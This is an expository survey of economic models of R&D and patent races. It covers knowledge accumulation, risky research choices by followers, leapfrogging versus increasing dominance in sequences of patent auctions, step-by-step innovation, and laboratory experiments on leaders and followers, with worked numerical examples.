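Research adds to the stock while forgetting removes a fraction δ of it each year, for instance because experienced staff leave.

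Doraszelski gives the example of research with bacterial cultures, which take time to grow. A culture that a firm started months ago may still produce the discovery, so a firm with many cultures growing has less need to start new ones. He calls this the *pure knowledge effect*.

If the cost of effort is ½u², a firm's best effort is

u = λ(P − Q) + q,

where P is the prize, Q is the value of the firm's present position, and q is the value of one more unit of knowledge. The first term is what the firm would gain by succeeding now. Success brings the same prize to both firms, but the leader already has the more valuable position, so it gains less.

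A simplified version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the prize is 1, there is no discounting, and effort u adds u to a firm's hazard rate. The leader's past work adds a fixed amount to its hazard rate, and neither firm's current work adds to its stock. Each firm's best effort is then 1 − Q.

| Leader's hazard rate from past work | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
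|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 73% |

The follower works harder as the leader's advantage grows. A stronger leader will probably end the race soon, so the follower expects to pay for its extra effort only briefly. The leader is still the favourite, but in the second row it wins 58% of the time, compared with 64% if both firms worked at 0.67.

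Competition can also be fiercer when one firm is ahead than when the two are level. In the second row, the two firms together spend 0.39 per unit of time, compared with 0.37 if the same amount of past knowledge were split evenly between them.

In the full model, current research also builds knowledge for later, and that knowledge is worth less if the race is about to end. A firm may therefore raise or cut its spending as its rival learns more. In one of Doraszelski's examples, only past work affects the chance of discovery, and the follower always cuts its spending as the leader's stock of knowledge grows, though it still spends more than the leader. In another example, where current effort also affects the chance of discovery, firms spend less as their rival advances if the prize is small, and more if the prize is a hundred times larger.

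### When knowledge has increasing returns

Whether the follower works harder depends on ψ, which determines how much each extra unit of knowledge is worth. In Doraszelski's examples, the follower works harder if ψ is 1 or less. If ψ is 2, knowledge has increasing returns. With γ equal to 1, raising the knowledge stock from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the hazard rate, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.11. This gives the leader a stronger reason to keep adding to its stock.

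Early in such a race, the follower may work less than the leader. Later, the pure knowledge effect dominates. In Doraszelski's main example with increasing returns, the follower works harder than the leader once the two firms' knowledge stocks add up to about 0.64. If the race went on long enough, each stock would approach 0.54.

Forgetting also helps the follower, because the firm with more knowledge forgets more each year. Suppose firms forget 20% of their knowledge a year, and the leader has a stock of 1 and the follower 0.4. The leader has to add 0.2 a year to keep its stock constant, while the follower has to add only 0.08. The gap can therefore close even if the follower does less research than the leader. A leader that is far ahead may let its stock shrink for a while, then resume building when the follower gets closer.

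In Doraszelski's model, the firms are equally efficient and their knowledge grows without luck, so the follower narrows the gap but never leapfrogs the leader. In one simulation, the leader starts with 150% of the long-run knowledge stock and the follower with none. The follower works harder throughout and wins about 28% of the time. If Celera and the Human Genome Project had been equally efficient, Celera would, in this model, have won by luck while still behind in knowledge.

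These results are numerical because the equations have no general closed-form solution. Doraszelski approximated each firm's value with polynomials and solved the model for 1,458 sets of parameters, half with ψ equal to 1 and half with ψ equal to 2.

| | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower spends more at every position checked | All sets | 13% of sets |
| Gap in knowledge closes at every position checked | All sets | 68% of sets |
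| Competition is fiercest when the firms are level | No sets | 74% of sets |

He first excluded the 3% of sets where the approximation was too inaccurate. He also set aside the fewer than 1% that contradicted some of his results, because he traced the contradictions to numerical errors. The pattern is therefore well supported over a wide range of cases, but he did not prove it for all of them.

### Why the stage models predict the opposite

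Harris and Vickers's model is memoryless within each stage, and a firm must complete every stage before it can win. Doraszelski drops both assumptions. In Vickers's two-stage race, the next success is worth 0.38 to the leader and 0.25 to the follower. In the simplified version of Doraszelski's model, if the leader's past work gives it a hazard rate of 0.5, success is worth 0.49 to the leader and 0.73 to the follower.

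The two models describe different kinds of research, so their predictions do not conflict. A stage model suits a project where researchers need one result before they can start work on the next, while Doraszelski's model suits a search where earlier experiments can still succeed by themselves.

Many projects fit neither description, because past work makes current work more productive. Doraszelski acknowledged that his results might change if knowledge and effort were multiplied rather than added. Suppose that, in the simplified example, the leader's knowledge doubles the hazard rate it gets from each unit of effort, and neither firm can succeed without current effort. The leader's effort is then 0.93 and the follower's is 0.82, and the leader wins 70% of the time, so knowledge accumulation does not always make the follower work harder than the leader.

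Doraszelski's model does not rule out epsilon-preemption in other races. In Fudenberg and colleagues' first model, past work raises the hazard rate, as it does in Doraszelski's, but firms have to work at a fixed pace or quit. Doraszelski's firms can cut their spending almost to nothing, so the follower never has to quit to avoid a loss.

### A bad gamble that helps the follower

A follower that cannot outspend the leader may still be able to choose riskier research. Suppose the leader has two steps left and the follower three. Each month, a firm can take one step for certain, or try a gamble that covers three steps with probability 1/4 and achieves nothing otherwise. The gamble averages only 0.75 steps a month. If both firms finish in the same month, each has an even chance of the prize.

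If both firms play safe, the leader finishes after two months and the follower always loses. If the follower gambles instead, it has a 1/4 chance of winning in the first month. If that fails, it can gamble again and may finish level with the leader in the second. Its overall chance of winning is

1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 34%.

Even a gamble that worked one time in ten, and averaged 0.3 steps, would give the follower a 14.5% chance.

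This strategy is attractive only to a firm that would otherwise lose, so the leader has no reason to copy it. The leader wins 66% of the time by playing safe against a follower that gambles, but only 59% if it also gambles in the first month. Level firms with two steps left should also play safe, since gambling would cut a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 34%.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one in a race with no fixed end. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, studied choices that affect the spread of outcomes but not the average. They found that patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both firms take risks when they are close, so one of them soon gets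 well ahead.

Firms may also risk something other than their progress. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which unsafe development moved a participant 1.5 steps a round instead of one, but increased that participant's exposure to private risk. The faster progress was certain, unlike in the follower's gamble above. The study attributes unsafe choices partly to fear of falling behind, along with early habits and responses to the opponent.

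### When to gamble and when to quit

A follower that can gamble must still decide when its chances no longer justify the cost. Liu (2023) models this decision in *Hail Mary Pass*, named after the long, desperate throw that a losing American football team makes near the end of a game.

Each firm pays the same yearly cost c whichever method it uses. The safe method makes one unit of progress a year. With the risky method, progress over a short time dt is

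(1 + π)dt + σdw,

where dw is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of dt. The number π is the difference in average progress between the two methods, and σ measures the risk. Only the firm currently ahead can make the discovery, at a hazard rate of h. A firm that quits cannot return.

The follower always takes the risk while it stays in the race, however poor the gamble is on average. If it played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never change, so the follower would be paying for research with no chance of winning. If a gamble goes badly, the follower can limit its loss by quitting.

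Suppose the prize is 20, research costs 2 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.4 a year, the discount rate is 10% and σ is 1. Solving Liu's equations with these numbers gives the following results.

| Average yearly progress with the risky method | Lead at which the follower quits | When the leader takes risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 years' work | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.22 years' work | Never |
| 1.0 | 1.44 years' work | Never |
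| 1.2 | 1.85 years' work | When at least 0.94 years' work ahead |
| 1.4 | 2.03 years' work | Always |

In the first row, the risky method makes no progress on average, yet the follower will use it until the leader is more than a year's work ahead.

In the fourth row, the risky method is slightly better on average, but not by enough for a leader with a small lead to choose it. A leader with a larger lead does choose it, because a little more progress could make the follower quit, and if the gamble goes badly, the leader will probably still be well ahead. The follower takes risks for a different reason, so a firm that takes risks is not necessarily behind.

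When the two methods make the same average progress, the lead at which the follower quits is

k = σ/√(2(r + h)) × ln(y + √(y² − 1)),

where r is the discount rate, y = (φ + √(φ² + 8))/4 and φ = hP/c. In the example, φ is 4 and k is 1.44. Since k is proportional to σ, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the quitting point to 0.14, or about seven and a half weeks' work. As σ approaches zero, so does the lead needed to make the follower quit, and epsilon-preemption returns.

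Liu's model is consistent with the epsilon-preemption models because it drops the assumption that firms have only one way of making progress. Luck also matters in Harris and Vickers's model, but firms there can choose only how hard to work. Liu lets firms choose how risky their research is but not how much they spend, so his model does not show whether a follower would prefer extra effort to a gamble. He also proves that the equilibrium is unique only among those that satisfy a standard set of equations for the firms' values.

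The follower's willingness to stay also depends on how the prize is divided. In an extension, Liu gives the follower a smaller chance of making the discovery and lets a contest organiser split a fixed budget between winner and loser. If the leader's hazard rate is 0.4, the follower's is 0.1 and research costs 2 a year, giving everything to the winner is best for budgets between 5 and 8. For budgets between 8 and 20, an almost equal split is better because it keeps both firms in the race, which speeds up the discovery.

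### Choosing a different path from the leader

The follower's chance of catching up also depends on whether its research tends to succeed or fail together with the leader's. If both firms test the same material, they will both succeed or both fail, and the gap will stay the same. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, showed that a follower may choose a less promising path to avoid this.

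Suppose one path has a 50% chance of producing a step forward and another has a 40% chance, independently of the first. If the leader takes the better path and the follower the worse one, the gap between them can grow, shrink or stay the same.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The follower gains a step on the leader | 20% |
| The leader gains another step | 30% |
| The gap stays the same | 50% |

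On average, the gap grows by a tenth of a step. But if the follower had taken the same path as the leader, it could not have closed the gap.

A leader that is far enough ahead would rather match the follower's choice of research path, because it has more to lose from being caught than to gain from extending its lead. In two-boat sailing races, the leading boat copies the other's course. The research firms choose at the same time, so each has to be unpredictable. If the paths are equally promising, each firm chooses each with probability 1/2. If one is slightly better, the leader is more likely to take it and the follower less likely, so the gap grows on average.

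This is increasing dominance without any difference in spending, since both firms have the same fixed budget. Cabral drops the usual assumption that firms' successes are independent and lets firms choose how correlated those successes are. His result complements the models of effort, but it applies only when neither path is much better than the other, since otherwise both firms take the better one. Cabral also suspected that the leader's choice would be more complicated with three or more firms, as it is in sailing.

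### Long shots when ordinary research costs too much

A follower may also try an unlikely method because mastering the usual one would take too much effort. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, gives the example of Bednorz and Müller's discovery in superconductivity. In the mid-1980s, most experts expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Neither scientist was an expert in these compounds, and catching up became harder as others' research progressed. Trying an unconventional ceramic therefore took comparatively little effort.

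In Andrews's model, the standard method costs more the further a follower falls behind, because the follower has to reproduce more of the leader's knowledge. The cost of the unconventional method stays the same, but the same effort is less likely to succeed with it. Suppose a success by the standard method costs an average of 4 for a firm one step behind, 8 at two steps and 16 at three. If a success by the unconventional method always costs an average of 10, a follower that cared only about average cost would switch when it was three steps behind.

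A success by either method takes the follower past the leader, no matter how far behind it was, so Andrews drops the requirement that a follower complete the steps it missed. His model suits technologies where a new approach can bypass old knowledge, while Harris and Vickers's model suits those where every firm must pass through the same stages.

The unconventional method also limits the discouragement effect. Once the follower switches, it no longer reduces its effort as it falls further behind, because neither its research costs nor its reward for success depends on the gap. But in Andrews's simulations, making the unconventional method cheaper reduces both firms' efforts when they are close. The follower has less reason to fear falling far behind, and the leader gains less from a large lead because a distant follower remains a threat.

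## Whether the winner of one race wins the next

In most of the models so far, a single prize ends the contest. In many industries, however, the winner soon has to compete for a better technology, and the result of one race changes what each firm stands to gain from the next. If the leader keeps winning, the gap between the firms grows from one race to the next, a pattern called increasing dominance. If the follower wins each time, the lead alternates, which economists call *action-reaction*.

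*The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations* (Vickers, 1986) models two firms that bid, at the start of each period, for a patent on a technology with lower production costs than any before it. As in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, only the winner pays, and it pays the most that the other firm would have offered. The winner becomes the technological leader, however far behind it was, and the loser keeps its old technology. Both firms then sell their products until the next auction.

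### Bidding for the last technology

Backward induction starts with the last race. Suppose the leader can make a product for 3 a unit and the follower for 4, and the last patent would cut the winner's cost to 2. The market price is 10 minus the total quantity sold.

The value of the patent depends on how the firms compete for customers. Under *quantity competition*, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Each firm then earns (10 − 2 × its own cost + its rival's cost)²/9.

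| | Follower's profit | Leader's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower wins the patent | 9.00 | 4.00 | 13.00 |
| Leader wins the patent | 1.78 | 11.11 | 12.89 |

The follower would earn 9 by winning and 1.78 by losing, so the patent is worth 7.22 to it. The leader would earn 11.11 by winning and 4 by losing, so the patent is worth 7.11 to the leader. The follower therefore outbids the leader, pays 7.11 and takes the lead.

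The firm whose victory gives the higher joint profit always wins the auction. Let F₁ and F₀ be the follower's profits from winning and losing, and let L₁ and L₀ be the leader's. The follower bids more if F₁ − F₀ > L₁ − L₀, which is equivalent to F₁ + L₀ > L₁ + F₀. The left side of the second inequality is the joint profit if the follower wins, and the right side is the joint profit if the leader wins.

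In the example, a win by the follower means that neither firm still produces at a cost of 4, which helps joint profit. A win by the leader leaves it facing a weaker rival, so the price stays higher and more of the output comes from the new technology. Vickers found that, if both firms would stay in the market whoever won, the follower wins the last race when

2(A − c) > 5b + 8s.

Here A is the price at which demand falls to zero, c is the leader's present cost, b is the follower's cost disadvantage, and s is how far the new technology's cost is below the leader's present cost. In the example, the left side is 14 and the right side is 13. The leader would win if the follower's present cost were 5 instead of 4, or if the new technology cut the winner's cost to 1 instead of 2.

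Under *price competition* with identical products, buyers all choose the cheaper firm, so the firm with the lower cost can take the whole market by charging just under its rival's cost. If the follower won the patent, its rival's cost would be 3, so it would sell 7 units at a price of 3 and earn 7. If the leader won, its rival's cost would be 4, so it would sell 6 units at a price of 4 and earn 12. Either firm would earn nothing if it lost, so the patent is worth 7 to the follower and 12 to the leader. The leader wins again, pays 7 and keeps 5.

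Vickers also studied cases between quantity competition and price competition, using an index of how fiercely firms compete. Fiercer competition always shifts the balance towards the leader. In the example, the leader starts to win when the index is only about 5% of the way from quantity competition to price competition.

### Looking ahead to later races

If another race will follow, a firm has to consider more than its profit in the next period. Its costs after this race will affect who wins the next one and how much the winner has to pay.

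Suppose the leader starts with a cost of 4 and the follower with 5. They bid first for a technology with a cost of 3 and later for one with a cost of 2. Under quantity competition, the first race has the following consequences.

| | If the follower wins the first race | If the leader wins the first race |
|---|---|---|
| The firms' costs after the first race | 3 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Joint profit before the last race | 9.89 | 10.00 |
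| Winner of the last race | The firm with a cost of 4 | The firm with a cost of 3 |
| Winning bid in the last race | 7.11 | 8.56 |
| Joint profit after the last race | 13.00 | 13.89 |
| Joint total, after paying the last bid | 15.78 | 15.33 |

Winning the first race is worth 9.67 to the follower and 9.22 to the leader, so the follower wins it. The original leader then wins the last race, so the lead changes hands twice. Joint profits would be higher in both periods if the original leader won the first race, but it would then have to pay more to win the last one.

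Vickers gave a condition that guarantees action-reaction throughout a sequence. Whatever the best technology in use, the firms' joint profit in a period must be higher when the other firm has the next-best technology than when it has any older one. The follower then wins every race. The proof works backwards:

1. The follower wins the last race because its victory gives the higher joint profit.
2. Now consider an earlier race, and suppose the follower will win every race after it. The winner of the present race will then lose the next one. The firms' costs after that next race will therefore be the same whoever wins now.
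3. The present race can therefore affect only the profits before the next race and the size of the next winning bid.
4. By the condition, joint profits before the next race are higher if the follower wins now.
5. The next winning bid is also lower, because a leader gains less by staying ahead of a close rival than by staying ahead of a distant one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, firms with costs of 2 and 5 earn more jointly than firms with costs of 2 and 3, so the condition fails, yet the lead still alternates. But the result depends on the starting gap. If the leader had a cost of 3 and the follower 5 before the last race, the leader would win again.

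### When the follower earns nothing

Under price competition, the leader wins both races in the example. If it wins the first, it earns 10 before the last race, then pays 7 for a technology that earns it 15, for a total of 18. If the follower wins the first race, it earns 6, then pays 7 for a technology that earns it 12, for a total of 11. Because the loser of the first race never earns anything, the first patent is worth 18 to the leader and 11 to the follower.

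Vickers proved that the leader wins every race in his model if the follower's profit is always zero. Joint profit then equals the leader's profit, which is highest when its rival is as far behind as possible.

The leader may not win every race even if the condition for action-reaction is reversed, so that joint profits are higher when the follower has an older technology. If the leader will win every later race, the firm that loses now will stay behind for the rest of the sequence. A more efficient loser earns more during that time and has less reason to bid for later patents, which makes them cheaper for the winner. Both effects raise the joint payoff from a win by the present follower, which would leave the more efficient firm as the loser. Neither effect arises if losing firms earn nothing.

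The two patterns have different effects on customers.

| | Costs under quantity competition | Price | Costs under price competition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first race | 4 and 5 | 6.33 | 4 and 5 | 5.00 |
| After the first race | 3 and 4 | 5.67 | 3 and 5 | 5.00 |
| After the last race | 2 and 3 | 5.00 | 2 and 5 | 5.00 |

Price competition is better for customers at first, but then the leader keeps all the gains from its falling costs, because the price depends on what its rival can charge. Under quantity competition, customers pay less after every race.

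Vickers offered the link between the type of competition and the pattern of leadership as a conjecture, since his general model does not specify how firms set prices or quantities. Later work shows that price competition does not always protect a leader. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987), in *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, studied auctions for patents on better products instead of cheaper production. The firms in their model compete on price, and the sequence of innovations determines whether the leader stays ahead or the follower overtakes it. A follower that loses a race can still make a profit from its lower-quality product if some customers want something cheaper.

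*The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) finds that leapfrogging is the usual outcome even though the firms compete on price. In the model, technology improves unpredictably and either firm can invest to cut its costs. The price stays flat for a while, then falls permanently when one firm overtakes the other.

### Followers that must catch up first

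In Vickers's auction, a firm can go from last to first with a single victory, whereas in step-by-step models a follower has to draw level before it can lead. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms whose efforts, along with chance, gradually widen or narrow the gap between them. They found that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' joint payoff.

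The reason is much the same as in the auction. Suppose widening the gap slightly would add 5 to the value of the leader's position and take 3 from the follower's. The leader works harder because it has more to gain from a wider gap than the follower has to lose, and the joint payoff rises by 2 if the leader succeeds. If widening the gap would instead add 3 to the leader's position and take 5 from the follower's, the follower works harder and the gap tends to close.

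Joint payoffs depend on research costs as well as profits. If level firms spend heavily to get ahead, both save money once a gap opens, and this favours the leader. Budd and colleagues also found that expectations about effort can be self-fulfilling, because the firms' efforts determine how the gap is likely to move, which in turn determines how much effort is worthwhile. In some of their simulated equilibria, the follower works harder even though every other effect favours the leader.

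*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) applied this approach to a whole economy, with two competing firms in each industry. A follower draws level with one innovation, however far behind it is, and takes the lead with a second. Firms that are level have the strongest reason to invest, because an innovation lets them escape close competition.

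A simplified version shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose customers spend a total of 1 a year on the two firms' products, and each innovation cuts the innovator's production cost by 20%. A firm pays x²/2 a year to innovate at a hazard rate of x, firms do not discount future profits, and a leader can never be more than one step ahead. The results depend on whether customers see the two products as identical or as only moderate substitutes.

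| | Moderate substitutes | Identical products |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit when one step behind | 0.304 | 0 |
| Yearly profit when level | 0.333 | 0 |
| Yearly profit when one step ahead | 0.364 | 0.200 |
| Effort of each firm when level | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Follower's effort | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Share of the time that the firms are level | 26% | 17% |

When products are identical, level firms compete away all their profits, so each has a lot to gain by getting ahead. A follower earns no immediate profit by drawing level, so it does research only for the chance to take the lead afterwards, and its effort is about 40% of a level firm's. When products are moderate substitutes, the follower's profit rises as soon as it draws level, and its effort is about 70% of a level firm's. The leader does no research in either case because it already has the largest lead that this version of the model allows.

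Fiercer competition therefore makes level firms innovate faster, but firms spend less time level. In the simplified version, the first effect is stronger. When products are identical, a firm improves on the best existing technology every 4.6 years on average, compared with 7.7 years when they are moderate substitutes. Aghion and colleagues, who put no limit on the gap, also found that fiercer competition usually speeds up growth.

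A leader that can extend its lead still has some reason to keep working. With identical products, moving one step ahead raises a firm's yearly profit by 0.20, a second step adds 0.16 and a third adds 0.13. These immediate gains shrink as the lead grows because each step leaves less cost to cut.

### Working to keep a lead

A leader may also invest to stop its rival from drawing level. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) isolates this motive in a model of two firms, each of which can only be ahead, level or behind. Each success moves a firm up one position, but a leader cannot get further ahead, so it invests only to keep its rival from catching up. Rasmusen later abandoned the draft because other researchers were publishing similar work.

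Suppose two firms race for two periods. At the end the leader receives 1,000, or each firm receives 500 if they are level. If both spend the same amount in a period, each has a 30% chance of gaining a step on the other. Spending s raises a firm's own chance, and lowers its rival's, by 0.4√(s/1,000).

| | Leader's spending | Follower's spending | Each firm's spending when level |
|---|---|---|---|
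| First period | 5.8 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Last period | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

In the last period, the leader and the follower spend the same amount because the follower would gain 500 by drawing level and the leader would lose 500 if it did. Firms that are level spend more because each could either move ahead or fall behind, so each has twice as much at stake.

The leader spends more in the first period. At the start of the last period, being ahead is worth 840, being level 460 and being behind 140. The leader therefore loses 380 if the follower draws level, while the follower gains only 320. Both firms would spend heavily in the last period if they were level, so the discouragement effect applies here too. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, the leader has an additional reason to work harder that is absent here, because it is nearer the finish.

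Rasmusen proved this result for the last two periods and argued that it holds in all earlier ones, but he acknowledged in an appendix that the longer proof was flawed.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied firms that innovate repeatedly and measured a firm's lead by how many more innovations it had than its rival. He found that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A leader invests once it is far enough ahead, because a few more successes could secure a lasting advantage. A follower invests to regain the lead and to keep its rival from securing such an advantage.

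In Harris and Vickers's tug-of-war, effort is instead highest when the firms are level and falls as they move apart. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports laboratory experiments on a race without an end. Participants invested most when they were close to their rivals, which fits the tug-of-war better than Hörner's result.

### Entering at the frontier

Much of the difference between these models' results comes from how far a single success advances a follower. In Vickers's auction, it puts the follower ahead of the leader. In Aghion and colleagues' model, it brings the follower level with the leader. In a strict step-by-step race, it closes the gap by only one step.

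Suppose a follower is five steps behind, and each new success is equally likely to come from either firm. The table gives the follower's chance of leading after ten more successes.

| What one success does for a follower | Successes needed to lead if the leader stands still | Chance of leading after ten more successes |
|---|---|---|
| Puts it in the lead | 1 | 50% |
| Brings it level | 2 | 33% |
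| Closes the gap by one step | 6 | 5.5% |

These figures ignore changes in effort, but the rule affects effort too. Rasmusen showed that if a success could take the follower straight into the lead, both firms would make the same effort. In the two-period example, each would spend 6.4 in the first period and 40 in the last, whatever its position. A follower that overtakes the leader gains as much as the leader loses, and no costly period of level competition follows.

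Vickers's result therefore applies best when a firm can use the newest technology without having mastered the ones before it. *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races* (Delbono, 1989) extends Vickers's model to smaller innovations, which do not let a follower overtake the leader with a single win. Each firm's profits then depend on its technological history, and the leader may increase its lead or gradually lose it. A follower that keeps winning may still need several victories to take the lead.

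The rule matters even more to a firm that is not yet in the industry. In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum assumed that challengers can compete for the next innovation without having made any earlier ones. One firm has a monopoly until a challenger succeeds and takes its place. The incumbent invests less than each challenger because an innovation would partly replace profits it already earns.

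Vickers analyzed a version with an endless sequence of innovations that all earn the same yearly profit. The incumbent then does no research, because another innovation would add nothing to its income. Suppose the incumbent earns 1 a year, the discount rate is 10%, and a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 a year. A single challenger chooses a hazard rate of 0.78 and takes over after about 15 months on average. With four challengers, each chooses only 0.46, because it expects to be the incumbent for less time if it wins. Together they replace the incumbent after about six and a half months on average.

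If newcomers had to repeat every earlier step, the same incumbent would be much safer. A challenger six steps from the lead would have to pay for five successes that earned it no profit, and the incumbent could extend its lead before the challenger caught up.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, followers sometimes catch up with the leader by copying its technology instead of innovating. A little imitation nearly always speeds up growth, because firms invest the most when they are level, and copying brings them level more often. But as copying becomes very easy, growth falls towards zero, since a firm gains almost nothing from an innovation that its rival can match at once.

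## What experiments and industry studies show

In most experiments, leaders spend more than followers, though by less than the models predict. The best-known industry studies find that followers innovate more. In the models, whether a follower gives up, keeps pace or fights back depends on the rules of the race. Economists can impose those rules on paid volunteers in a laboratory, choose who starts ahead and record what everyone spends, but in real industries they have only the data that firms reveal.

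### Tests of Harris and Vickers's race

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, had people play Harris and Vickers's race to a finish line. In theory, the leader invests more than the follower, and the contest approaches a monopoly as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a wide gap did not produce anything like a monopoly.

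One prediction, that players who were level would invest more as they neared the finish, did seem to hold. But Zizzo's players tended to invest more the further they got, so this result may have had little to do with rivalry.

The design also makes the results hard to interpret. The first player to win ten rounds took the prize, and each player had a limited budget. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, point out that players with limited budgets must also decide how to spread their money over the rounds. A leader who spends little may be saving for later rounds.

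Deck and Sheremeta (2019), in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, report what they believe is the first tug-of-war experiment. Behaviour in it also departed notably from the standard theory.

Breitmoser and colleagues studied a race with many prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the race's parameters determine whether rivals keep competing or one of them gains a lasting lead. Participants responded far less to these changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions one player gained a lasting lead.

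*Quantal response* theory fitted participants' behaviour better than the standard theory. It assumes that people choose more profitable options more often, but not always. In one version, a follower that would lose 1 by continuing does so 27% of the time, and a follower that would lose 3 does so 5% of the time. Behaviour therefore changes gradually, whereas under the standard theory it switches suddenly. Epsilon-preemption depends on that sudden switch, so a follower with little to lose by continuing may often continue.

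### A head start of two points

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' three-speed race. Their 94 participants played 470 races in pairs. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money. In each round, a player could do nothing, buy one point for 0.2 or buy two points for 0.8. If both players bought points, each received an extra one, representing knowledge leaked from the other player.

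As in the original model, level players should run fast and a player two or more points behind should quit. Each player played ten races against changing opponents, starting level or two or four points apart. The trailing player, or both players if they were level, started at zero in half the races and at eight in the other half.

Players who began ahead won about 95% of the time. In the longer races, average effort on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers, which is the order the theory predicts. But followers did not give up as soon as predicted.

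| Gap in points | Followers who did nothing | Followers who went slowly | Followers who ran fast | Leaders who ran fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% | 51% |

About 94% of the time, followers who trailed by five or more points did nothing. Preemption therefore occurred, but it usually required a lead of four or five points instead of two.

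Chasing the leader to the end was a poor investment. In a longer race that started two points apart, a follower that ran fast and lost would spend 4, so it needed a 20% chance of winning the prize of 20 to break even. But players who started ahead won or shared the prize about 95% of the time, so those who started behind won it outright in at most about 5% of races.

However, the prize was only 5 Canadian dollars, and a full losing chase cost one dollar. A follower who quit at once might also have had to watch the rival take 14 steps of about a minute each, so some players may have spent the dollar just to have something to do. Others were still learning, since choices moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions.

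This extra competition wasted money. In theory, a two-point head start eliminates waste because the follower never spends anything. In the longer races, pairs that started two points apart lost 20% of their maximum possible joint payoff. Pairs that started level lost 27%, less than the 38% the theory predicts, partly because one player often got ahead and the competition eased.

Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge had leaked. Kassab and Xie interpret the leak as an incentive to invest. But knowledge leaked only if both players had invested, and players who were racing in one round were probably more likely to be racing in the next, which could also explain the higher investment.

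Two related experiments also partly fit the theory. Silipo (2005) let players in a race based on Fudenberg and colleagues' model choose whether to cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) tested step-by-step innovation and found that stronger product competition made level firms invest more and followers invest less.

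### Winning the first of three rounds

Mago and colleagues avoided tight budgets and used the shortest contest in which a player can fall behind and recover. Two players competed for 100 francs, an experimental currency, and the first to win two rounds took the prize. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning a round equalled their share of the two players' total spending on it. The experiment had 108 participants, 36 in each of three versions, and everyone played 20 contests against changing opponents.

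Backward induction gives the equilibrium in the simplest version:

1. In a deciding third round, each player spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so reaching that round is worth 25.
2. In the second round, the leader would raise its position from 25 to 100 by winning, a gain of 75. The follower would raise its position from 0 to 25.
3. The leader therefore spends three times as much as the follower, 14.1 against 4.7, and wins the second round 75% of the time.

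Mago and colleagues call this advantage *strategic momentum* because it comes from what each player has at stake. It is the discouragement effect seen from the leader's side. The winner of the first round spent only slightly more than the follower in the second, 28.5 against 23.5, and won that round 61% of the time. Theory predicted that the follower would cut its spending by more than two thirds after losing the first round, but it spent slightly more than before.

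In another version, the winner of each round also received a prize of 25. Konrad and Kovenock's theory suggests that such prizes keep a follower competing, and the follower's second-round spending rose from 23.5 to 28.1. But the leader's rose more, from 28.5 to 37.0, and the contest was not significantly more likely to reach a third round.

A winner might also do better because success makes it more confident, an effect Mago and colleagues call *psychological momentum*. To test this, they designed a third version in which both players had 75 at stake in the second round. It kept the round prizes but made luck more important, so that a player who spent twice as much as its rival won a round only 57% of the time, instead of 67%. In the second round, the first-round winner spent 24.4 and the loser 23.3, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the first-round winner won 51% of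 the time. Confidence therefore seems to have had little effect.

Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their players performed a task instead of spending money, and chance helped decide each round. To isolate the effect of winning the first round, they compared winners and losers who had the same probability of winning it. Winning raised a player's chance of winning the second round by 20 percentage points.

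Descamps and colleagues then changed the contest to find the cause. In one version, the throw of a die decided the third round. With a prize of 100, reaching that round was worth 50 to each player, so both had 50 at stake in the second. This should have removed strategic momentum, but the first-round winner still did better. In another version, a die decided the first round instead. The leader had more at stake but had not shown greater strength, and gained no momentum. The effect also disappeared when the researchers told players exactly how both had performed in the first round and what their chances had been.

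They concluded that players treated an early win as evidence of who was stronger. This may explain why Mago and colleagues found no psychological momentum. In their experiment, a franc bought the same chance of winning for everyone, so players could not infer ability from a win. This difference does not explain why strategic momentum appeared in only one of the two experiments. That may be because people adjust a sum of money more readily than the effort they put into a task.

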